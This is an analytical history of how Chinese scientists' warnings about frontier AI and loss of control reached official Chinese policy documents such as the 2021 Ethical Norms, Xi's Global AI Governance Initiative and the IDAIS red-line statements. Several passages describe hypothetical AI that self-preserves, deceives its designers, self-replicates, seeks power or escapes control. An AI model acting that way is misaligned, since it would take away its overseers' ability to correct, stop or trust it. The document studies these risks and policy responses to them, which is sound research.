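# How Chinese experts brought frontier AI and loss-of-control risk into official policy documents

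## How expert advice reaches Chinese policy documents

Since 2021 the Chinese government has issued binding rules on artificial intelligence, most of them about what AI systems put online. Over the same years, official documents have come to include the concern that the most capable AI systems could cause disasters or escape human control. Chinese leaders had long asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". By September 2025 a national standards committee had adopted a much more specific principle of AI governance, "prevent loss of control".

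A small group of Chinese scientists and policy scholars had already given that warning in public, the earliest of them around 2020. It is harder to tell whether officials took it from them, because most drafting happens in private and the Chinese state had its own reasons to include such language, including diplomacy, the Party's general wish to control powerful technologies, and AI incidents abroad. Answering the question requires examining each document separately and knowing what the Chinese terms mean, which documents matter, who writes them and how outsiders can contribute.

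### Frontier risk, loss of control and anquan

Frontier AI risk is the chance that the most capable general-purpose AI systems cause large-scale harm, either because someone misuses them or because they malfunction. An example of misuse would be a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen: a system evades its developers, acquires resources by itself, copies itself and accumulates power. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists some possible causes, including a capability for deception and "misalignment", meaning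 that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) came out of a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where Chinese and American experts proposed 20 risk terms and exchanged definitions for nine of them. Their definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely. On the Chinese side, Zhang and colleagues apply the word to events that cause dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan. The American experts at Brookings reserve it for events that permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or knock out half its infrastructure or livable environment. A claim that Chinese officials worry about catastrophic AI risk could therefore refer to anything from an accident with dozens of casualties to the devastation of a whole country.

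The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes some official statements about AI ambiguous. In a 2018 speech, Xi Jinping said that China must ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. This could mean that AI systems should be safe and not misbehave, or that the technology should be in national hands and secure against foreign suppliers and saboteurs. "Controllable" could likewise mean controlled by the operator or by Beijing. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judges from the context that leaders who repeated this phrase over the years mainly had national security and sovereign control in mind. Xi's statement was therefore probably not an early warning about runaway AI, although it can look like one in English.

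The word *anquan* also covers political security. In spring 2025 Chinese authorities issued a standard for generative AI services that lists 31 *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the seventeen companies that signed a public pledge on AI safety in December 2024 also contributed to this standard. Alex Colville, who wrote the analysis, infers that the signatories probably mean political security first when they say "AI safety", and he warns Western readers not to assume that everyone now shares the same fears.

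The warning is fair, but the overlap of names shows only that these drafters use *anquan* (safety or security) in its political sense. They may have other senses in mind as well, since two scientists who contributed to the same standard had also co-written a paper on international AI safety. Readers can tell what *anquan* means in a given sentence only from the surrounding text. *Shikong* (loss of control) is less ambiguous, so it is the better word to trace.

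### Which documents carry weight, and who writes them

Two bodies come up constantly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and it has a place in both the Party and the government. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes technical standards and guidance. In descending order of political authority, the documents look like this:

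| Kind of document | Who writes it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | A Party drafting group, with material from ministries | Directs the whole party-state; regulators still need rules to apply it | The 2020 outline on a "rule of law-based society", which put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on the agenda |
| Leader's speech, or readout (the official summary) of a closed meeting | The leader's staff; state media publish it | Sets direction; officials avoid contradicting it | Xi's 2018 remark on *anquan*, reliable and controllable AI |
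| Law | The national legislature, on drafts from government bodies or its own staff | Legally binding | The Cybersecurity Law, with new language on AI risk since October 2025 |
| Ministry policy | Bureaus inside the ministry, with outside advisers | Ranges from binding rules to ethical guidance | The CAC's 2023 interim measures on generative AI |
| Technical standard | Committees of specialists, institutes and companies | Often only "recommended" | The 2025 standard with the 31 risks |
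| Non-binding framework | TC260 and the national cyber emergency response team, under CAC guidance | None directly; later standards build on it | The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its updates |

The documents rank differently by legal force. Regulators cannot fine a company under a speech by Xi, but the CAC's interim measures require providers of certain generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A "recommended" standard can also constrain companies in practice. China Media Project notes that a company must file its model with the CAC before legally launching it in China, and that the CAC checks the model against its standards.

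Lower-level officials also get ideas into top-level documents. The CAC had been working on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes since 2019, and its officials got both topics into the Central Committee's outline of December 2020, which then gave the CAC its mandate to regulate them. Similarly, the Ministry of Science and Technology drafted a document on research ethics in 2021, and the Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) issued the final version in 2022. An expert who wants a sentence in a top-level document may therefore do best to start with a mid-level official.

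Expert influence is harder to trace in higher-ranking documents. The Central Committee's outline deals with AI in one item of a very long list, and nobody outside the process can see who proposed that item. Standards and frameworks matter least politically, but an expert's contribution is easier to recognise in them because they run to many pages and use technical vocabulary.

### The routes open to an expert

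*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the process as a funnel with four layers: events in the world; the ideology of Xi and the Party; a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue; and the bureaucracies that write the text. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the direction and can block what he dislikes, but as of 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that he was managing AI rules in detail, which left a fair amount for others to decide.

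Regulators also need experts' help because the CAC has long experience of policing online content but much less of machine learning. When its officials first met staff of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to discuss the company's algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the staff used metaphors instead. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Most offer comments or attend workshops. Some write commissioned reports, and a few draft clauses themselves, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small group".

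Which scholars are invited to advise depends a good deal on which CAC bureau drafts the rules, since each bureau head has a network of trusted scholars. A legal bureau appears to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms, and a cybersecurity bureau the 2023 draft on generative AI, so a professor central to one could easily have had no part in the other. The bureau's draft goes to the rest of the CAC, then to other ministries, then to the public for comment, and then back to the ministries before publication. By the time the public can comment, officials have already bargained over the text twice, first within the CAC and then with other ministries.

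Experts also advise the government through more regular routes. Ministries keep standing advisory committees. The Ministry of Science and Technology's committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chairs, published a set of ethical norms in 2021. Universities and think tanks also send leaders short internal memos called *neican* (内参, "internal reference"), which can reach very senior readers but are almost never seen by outsiders. The rarest route is a lecture to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, at one of its study sessions. As of August 2024, the only scientist to have led such a session on AI was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who runs a major AI laboratory.

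Standards work is less prestigious but probably reaches more people. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee and brought academics and platform companies together in workshops. Within about a year the committee had drafted technical requirements for news recommendation systems, and the alliance had turned them into a certificate that companies could obtain. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who headed that committee, became head of the alliance's new committee on AI safety and security in September 2023. Experts who gain experience on content rules are thus available when officials turn to other risks.

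Finally, scholars publish signed interpretations that explain a new document to the public, often on the regulator's own website. After the CAC issued rules on online video and deepfakes in 2019, for instance, it reposted an analysis that praised it for responding to the urgent demands of the masses. Such commentaries can show how officials want people to read an unclear clause. They are weak evidence that the commentator helped write the document, since the regulator may have approached a friendly scholar only after the text was finished.

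### Why professors outrank executives

Technology executives dominate much of the AI policy debate in Washington. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that academics fill the government's advisory bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main channels for policy ideas. University presidents are generally Party officials, so a leading university is partly inside the political system, and its scholars can bring foreign ideas to officials without appearing to lobby for a product.

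Executives have also seen that criticising the government in public can hurt a company. Xi himself decided to cancel the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group after such criticism from Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. This very likely made other founders more careful.

Companies still have some influence. Their staff help write standards, and the larger firms run their own policy think tanks. But they mostly lack the standing to warn the country that its AI industry might be building something dangerous, and they would probably not seem disinterested if they did.

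To keep their standing, academics have to limit what they propose. Few will argue against a position Xi has taken, and officials can choose whom to invite. An adviser's views may match official policy because the adviser persuaded someone, or because officials picked an adviser who already agreed with them.

### Five people

Andrew Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, during a thirty-year career in the United States. He returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University, where he now leads the College of AI. Xi praised Yao's work in a public letter in 2024. Yao's access to policymakers seems to rest on this kind of prestige and on his famous undergraduate class, whose graduates run leading AI start-ups.

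Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu and is now dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He served as a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. Few people in China can both draw on experience inside the companies and speak as an academic, as he can.

Of the five, Xue Lan has the clearest formal channel for influencing domestic policy. He chairs the science ministry's committee and advises the State Council. He is a scholar of technology policy and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

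Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He sits on the committee that Xue chairs and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, so he has taken part in both the domestic and the diplomatic discussion.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which conducts the dialogue with Brookings. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but has little technical capacity of its own. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Xue's institute, where Fu is honorary dean.

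Four of the five experts work at Tsinghua, and several sign the same statements and speak at the same conferences, so their public agreement should count for less than agreement among experts with no ties to each other. Their prominence also doesn't give them the power to make decisions. Asia Society notes that Yao, Zhang and Zeng have no formal authority to negotiate for China.

### What counts as evidence of influence

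Four kinds of evidence help show whether an expert shaped a document. *Access* means the expert could reach the people drafting it, for example through a committee seat or a place at a workshop. *Matching wording* means the document contains the expert's phrase or an idea close to it. *Timing* means the expert used the phrase first, while the text could still be changed. *Testimony* means someone involved in the drafting has described where the passage came from.

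Matching wording is not enough to show that an expert influenced a policy document, even if the expert published first. Suppose a professor publishes an essay in March arguing that every powerful AI system needs an "emergency brake", and in June a ministry issues guidelines that contain the same phrase. The ministry's drafters may have found the phrase in a foreign report in January, and the professor may have read the same report. Or officials may have used it at a closed workshop in February, where the professor picked it up and then wrote the essay to support them. In both cases the guidelines would have had the same wording if the professor had said nothing. Scholars in China have good reason to adopt official language, so researchers need to rule out each time that the expert took the phrase from officials.

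The term "deep synthesis" is close to the strongest evidence of influence that wording and timing can provide. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report that argued for replacing "deepfakes" as the word for all AI-generated media with the more neutral "deep synthesis". Sheehan found that the new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but in January 2022 the CAC published a draft regulation on "deep synthesis". The term was so rare that the CAC probably didn't come up with it independently or take it from a source that Tencent had also used. Yet nobody has shown how it got into the draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or it may have spread among policy people until a drafter used it. The same dates would be much weaker evidence for a stock phrase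 such as "human control", which many people were using at once.

Testimony can close that gap. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of how delivery apps' algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights to meet their deadlines. The CAC's later regulation on recommendation algorithms is mostly about online content, but it includes a clause protecting workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the public outcry had prompted the clause. These advisers are anonymous, and advisers in general may remember their work as more consequential than it was, though in this case they credited the article and the outcry rather than themselves.

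Sometimes a policy has too many plausible sources to credit any one of them. The same regulation created a national registry of algorithms. Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, had called for one in 2016, and during the CAC's consultations another expert pointed to a directory of algorithms that New York City had set up for its own agencies. But Chinese officials had been making people register things, from construction projects to websites, for years before anybody suggested algorithms, so the CAC might well have built the registry without Liu's proposal or the New York example.

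## The first warnings and the phrase "human control", 2021 to 2023

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles that China wants other countries to adopt. One principle is that AI must always remain under human control. The expert committee that Xue Lan chairs at the science ministry had published this demand two years earlier, in the same sixteen Chinese characters, so the phrase is much easier to trace than the algorithm registry. The scientists who warned most clearly about runaway AI had started earlier and used different words.

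### Gao Wen's paper on artificial general intelligence

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote him among several Chinese experts with similar fears in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. A group at Peking University made a fuller argument in 2021. Its members included Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

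*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists Gao as the last of its seven authors. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one system that can handle every kind of intelligent task, whereas existing AI needs a new system for each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that people can control the first version of an AGI quite well, but that a system that develops itself can also design the rules of its own development, perhaps far more efficiently than people could. Each improvement then speeds up the next, until the system is far beyond human understanding. They illustrate the threshold with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and a rising sea covers whatever computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the task of designing AI.

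Losing control at that point would be dangerous because of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". People can control an AI system while it is weak, but once it surpasses them in every ability and has a consciousness like theirs, they can't easily tell whether it will keep obeying. Liu and colleagues argue that testing would not help much, because an AGI can work out its own strategies and good behaviour early in development is no guide to what it will do later. They compare the situation to that of an employer and an agent whose interests may differ. They conclude that if AI sets off an "intelligence explosion", the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic", in Sheehan's translation.

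The word "inevitably" is stronger than the Peking University paper's argument supports. The paper gives reasons to think that people couldn't check or correct such a system, but not that the system would pursue anything harmful. Bostrom's book argues for that step on the grounds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, but the paper leaves this argument out.

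The authors propose several countermeasures:

- Researchers should make models interpretable, so that people can see why a system acts as it does.
- Developers should write explicit rules into the part of the system that chooses actions, so that each action has to pass a check.
- Monitoring software should compare a running system's behaviour with what people expect, and interrupt it when the two diverge.
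- Engineers should agree on standards for model design, training, data and safety.
- Designers should choose an AGI's motives, and try to give it human values, before it becomes powerful.
- Countries should cooperate, and China should train more specialists.

They see difficulties in choosing an AI's motives. An AI told to keep people smiling might do it by stimulating their facial muscles, and rules detailed enough to prevent every such trick are unlikely to work the first time. Giving a machine human values would mean reproducing something that evolution took many thousands of years to produce.

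The paper also lists a machine's "autonomous consciousness" as one of three main sources of danger, along with models that people can't interpret and unreliable algorithms and hardware. Strangely, it still recommends research that might help an AGI develop such a consciousness. It favors a "controlled" intelligence explosion over stopping AGI, which was probably easier to accept for a government that wanted to lead the world in AI.

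Sheehan points out that these claims were already familiar abroad, and that the paper was notable because of Gao's influence in Chinese science and politics. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had also funded the work as a consulting project, which formally connected it to policy advice. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), a companion article from the same series, recommended that regulators widen their remit in stages as AI advances.

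It's harder to connect the AGI paper to the phrase "human control". *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* appeared online in June 2021, almost four months before Xue's committee published its norms, so it could have influenced them. The two circles also overlapped, since Gao's co-author Huang Tiejun had helped review Chinese work on AI ethics in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). But the committee's text doesn't mention AGI, self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, so there is no matching wording to support the connection.

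### The committee's Ethical Norms of September 2021

The committee issued its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" on September 25, 2021. The full Chinese text is in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). It has six basic norms and eighteen more specific ones for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The fourth basic norm is that AI must be "controllable and trustworthy". People must have the right to refuse an AI service, and to stop interacting with an AI system or halt its operation at any time. The norm ends with the demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as translated in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET adds that the document has no enforcement mechanism or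 penalties.

Sheehan sees the clause as the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy. That may be right, but the surrounding text suggests a more modest meaning. The rights listed just before it are mostly consumer rights, such as the right to turn off an app's recommendations. In its announcement, the ministry listed privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns the drafters had considered. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* also covered the norms as a matter of user rights, and as part of Beijing's campaign to rein in its big technology companies.

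Other passages fit Sheehan's reading better. Under Article 17, suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and be ready to help others intervene in an AI system. Under Article 8, managers should anticipate the risks of AI's development and set up early warning systems. Neither article mentions a system that resists being stopped.

The committee had been more explicit about the distant future two years earlier. In its governance principles of June 2019, the National Governance Committee for New Generation AI (2019) called for continued research into the potential risks of "more advanced" AI in the future, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humans. Just over three weeks before that, a group of Beijing institutions had released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), with Zeng Yi as lead drafter. These principles encouraged continuous research into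 the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and strategic designs to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature.

Two ideas appeared in the same order in both texts within a month, and Zeng belongs to the committee that published the later one. I think this is better evidence of one expert's influence than anything that connects Gao's paper to the norms.

The two groups may have shared drafts for months, though, in which case either could have borrowed from the other. The 2021 norms omit the reference to "more advanced" AI.

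### From the committee to Xi Jinping

The phrase reached Xi through Chinese diplomacy. In December 2021, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) said that AI weapon systems "must be under human control" and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), issued in November 2022, eleven months before Xi's Initiative, covers AI in general and says governments should require developers to "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans".

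Xue's committee and the drafters of the Initiative could instead have picked up the phrase "human control" from United Nations talks on weapons that select their own targets. Governments had been arguing there since 2014 about how much control people must keep over these weapons. In a Tsinghua report on the alliance politics of "human control", Zhu, Qiao and Su trace much of the disagreement to a lasting dispute over the term. Chinese diplomats therefore knew the phrase long before Xue's committee used it. Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* that they submitted the 2022 paper to a meeting on the UN convention that covers such weapons.

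The committee was probably the more direct source, because the 2022 paper repeats whole phrases from the 2021 norms, such as a demand that data be complete, timely, consistent, standardised and accurate, in the same order. The paper's sentence on human control evidently draws on both the norms and the military paper. It begins with a line from the norms about developers' self-discipline and continues with the military paper's warning against the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences.

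The Chinese text of the Initiative, on the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) page, matches the committee's work even more closely:

| Meaning | Committee's text | Initiative, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AI is always under human control | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (2021) | Identical, all 16 characters |
| Form AI governance frameworks, standards and norms with broad consensus | 形成具有广泛共识的人工智能治理框架和标准规范 (2021) | Identical, all 22 characters |
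| Auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy | 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (2019) | Identical, all 12 characters |
| Ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humans | 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展 (2019) | Adds four characters, so that AI benefits "the progress of human civilisation" |

These four matches in a document of a few pages are very unlikely to all be coincidences, though any one of them could be, since Chinese official prose is full of stock phrases. The drafters may have copied from the 2022 paper rather than from the committee, because the Initiative's paragraph on ethics covers the same points as that paper in nearly the same order, from accountability mechanisms to "ethical concerns at home and abroad". But the 2022 paper drew on the norms, so the committee is still the likely source either way.

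In 2021 the clause came at the end of a list of users' rights, but in 2022 and 2023 it became a duty of the organisations that develop AI. That is closer to what safety researchers ask for, because a user who can close an app has no control over whether its developer can still stop the underlying model.

Of the four kinds of evidence, the case is strong on access, wording and timing but weak on testimony. Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, explained the 2022 paper to readers of China Daily and listed the committee's principles and norms among the national guidelines on AI ethics. He also wrote that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", the usual term in the weapons debate. He didn't say who had drafted the paper or how the clause got into it.

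Chinese officials routinely reuse language that another part of the government has already approved. The phrase could therefore have passed from the committee to Xi without anyone persuading him, or even telling him, that AI might escape human control. The phrase very probably came from the committee, but the texts can't show whether its members changed what any leader believed.

### How "human control" differs from "controllable"

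The title of the consulting project behind Gao's paper used "controllable" in its older, national sense. It described the research as being on AI that is safe and *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "independently controllable", a standard term for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners. Gao's paper, which is about machines escaping their makers' control, thus appeared in a series on China's technological independence.

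The word "controllable" already had a technical sense as well. Under the heading "safe and controllable", the committee's 2019 principles called for AI systems that are more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and better able to withstand interference. In that passage, controllability is a property of the machine, regardless of its maker's nationality.

"Human control" removes some of the ambiguity because it specifies who must be in control. If a Chinese company built an AI system on Chinese chips and nobody could switch it off, the system would be controllable in the national sense but would plainly violate the clause in Xi's Initiative. To that extent, the 2023 phrase differs in substance from the older one.

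The departure is limited, however. The phrase doesn't specify which humans, so it is compatible with control by the Party. The Initiative doesn't use the word *shikong* (loss of control) or describe how people might lose control of an AI system, and the clause appears alongside routine requirements for explainability and accurate data. The older concern with national control also remains. Another paragraph opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off AI supply chains, an obvious reference to American restrictions on the export of advanced chips. Still, the phrase returned in Chinese rules on AI in 2026.

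### The public warnings of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese scientists began to talk much more openly about extreme risks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed it, as did Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety, where leading Chinese computer scientists met Western colleagues.

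Zeng took the warning to the UN Security Council on July 18, when he briefed its first meeting on AI. He said that AI carried a risk of human extinction, partly because people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In the same speech, he called for human control over all weapons that use AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the meeting that AI must not become a runaway horse.

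Wasil and Durgin quote other remarks from that year that were just as stark. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Zeng worried that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. Because Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, their collection shows that prominent Chinese experts held such views, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

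In late October Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Shanghai political scientist Gao Qiqi co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked AI development could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, and they called on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety soon repeated the call. Neither Xi's Initiative nor the declaration China signed in Britain a few weeks later includes such a figure.

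Xue's signature is the most relevant to the history of the phrase because he chaired the committee that had called for human control. By late 2023 he was publicly warning of extinction. He may already have had that danger in mind in 2021, or he may have begun to worry about it only after ChatGPT came out.

The paper came out about a week after Xi announced the Initiative, so its publication can't have influenced that text. The statements from May to July came early enough to have done so, and they may help explain why officials took a clause from an obscure ethics document and put it in Xi's Initiative. But the officials had also seen ChatGPT, and they knew Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety.

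### Why China signed the Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The declaration is more specific about control than Xi's Initiative. It warns that substantial risks may arise at the frontier of AI from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

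The sceptical explanation is that China mainly wanted a say in international rules on AI. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being shut out of international rule-making, and that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. The government's account partly supports him. *We will work with global community on AI*, a Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs article from the week after the summit, describes China as "an advanced AI power" and says it was time for the country to set out its own vision. The Initiative had done much the same two weeks before the summit. Most of its eleven proposals have little to do with runaway AI, and several are about status and access: equal rights to develop AI, no exclusive blocs, a stronger voice for developing countries, and talks on a governing body under the United Nations.

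Xue's committee had used the language of human control in a 2021 document for Chinese developers and users, two years before there was a safety summit to attend. This suggests that China did not use the language only to gain a place in international talks. The choice of Wu also fits a more serious interest, since his ministry oversees the committee, though a science minister was a natural guest at a technology summit.

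Diplomacy is enough to explain why China signed, since signing required almost nothing of it and kept it in the talks. It doesn't explain where the Chinese concern with human control came from. The two are connected, however, because Xi's Initiative had already committed China to keeping AI under human control. Wu could therefore sign a declaration about "issues of control" without accepting a foreign idea or going beyond what Xi had said.

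## Scientists' dialogues and the China AI Safety and Development Association

From October 18 to 20, 2023, two weeks before Wu Zhaohui went to Bletchley Park, some of China's best-known AI scientists met foreign colleagues at Ditchley Park, also in England, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and has issued a joint statement each time. The signatories ask governments for far more than Xi's Initiative offered, but their statements are relevant to official policy because several of the Chinese signatories later built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute and has some form of government support.

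### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also signed the statement. Xue Lan and Fu Ying did not sign this one.

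The signatories warned that future AI systems "may escape human control altogether" and that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. The text of IDAIS (2023) contains these requests:

- Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability should have to register it, even if it is an open-source copy.
- Governments should monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
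- Independent auditors should check the security and safety of frontier developers' models.
- If a system crosses an agreed red line, its operators should have to shut down every copy immediately.
- Leading developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

Xi's Initiative, released the same week, covers this only in its clause on human control. A government that took the clause literally would need most of the measures on the scientists' list, since it can't stop a model it doesn't know about. The shutdown rule would be very hard to apply to open-source models, though, because anyone may have downloaded a copy.

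The dialogue took place too late to affect the Initiative, but it might have affected what Chinese delegates said at Bletchley. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a news article according to which several Chinese academics attending the summit had signed the Ditchley statement. But their presence is only weak evidence that officials listened to them.

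### The Beijing red lines, March 2024

The second dialogue, in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, attracted many more Chinese signatories. Xue and Fu joined Yao, Zeng and the two Zhangs, as did Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen's co-author on the 2021 paper about artificial general intelligence. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists people from industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the start-up Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent appears on the lists for the first four meetings.

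The participants agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
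- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because tests are of little use if a system can hide what it can do. Gao's group had raised the same worry in 2021.

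Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, and the scientists admitted that researchers still had to work out how to test for the red lines. They wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. Under their proposal, governments would register large training runs as well as finished models, and a country could sell its AI on world markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met a global standard.

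On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers report that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This is good evidence that the scientists had access to senior officials, but much weaker evidence that the officials agreed with the red lines, since the organisers don't name them and hosts are usually polite to eminent visitors such as Turing Award winners. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, says that dialogues of this kind "informed" later negotiations between governments, which could mean little more than that the negotiators had read the statements.

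### Safety as a global public good

In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a report called "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Singer and colleagues identify Xue Lan as its lead drafter.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out, as with a lighthouse. Companies supply too little of such goods because they would bear the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit. Countries are also tempted to let others pay. AI safety research fits the description fairly well. A reliable test for deception in AI models would work as well in ten countries as in one, and if it averted a disaster, it would also protect countries that had paid nothing for it. If safety is a public good, states have a reason to fund the research together and share the results.

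The Ditchley statement had already called AI safety a global public good and asked for public and private money, though its Chinese version used a looser phrase, the world's "common interest" (共同利益). By the third dialogue, in Venice from September 5 to 8, 2024, the Chinese version used the economists' term for a public good (公共产品). Xue's report came out between the two meetings and he signed the Venice statement, so he may have brought the economic argument into the group. Or the translators may have been more careful the second time.

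The argument is less convincing when the research is sensitive. A technique that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers fear technical cooperation with China could inadvertently improve such dual-use capabilities. The Venice group answered that states should treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

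Yao, Fu and Zeng also signed in Venice, along with Zhang Hongjiang, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large government-backed institute. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three main proposals. Governments would agree on emergency plans through an international body, with common rules for registering models and reporting incidents. They would require developers to prove that powerful models are safe. They would also help pay for independent research, including ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI without learning its secrets. The statement doesn't include the one-third spending target, only a call for the research funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending.

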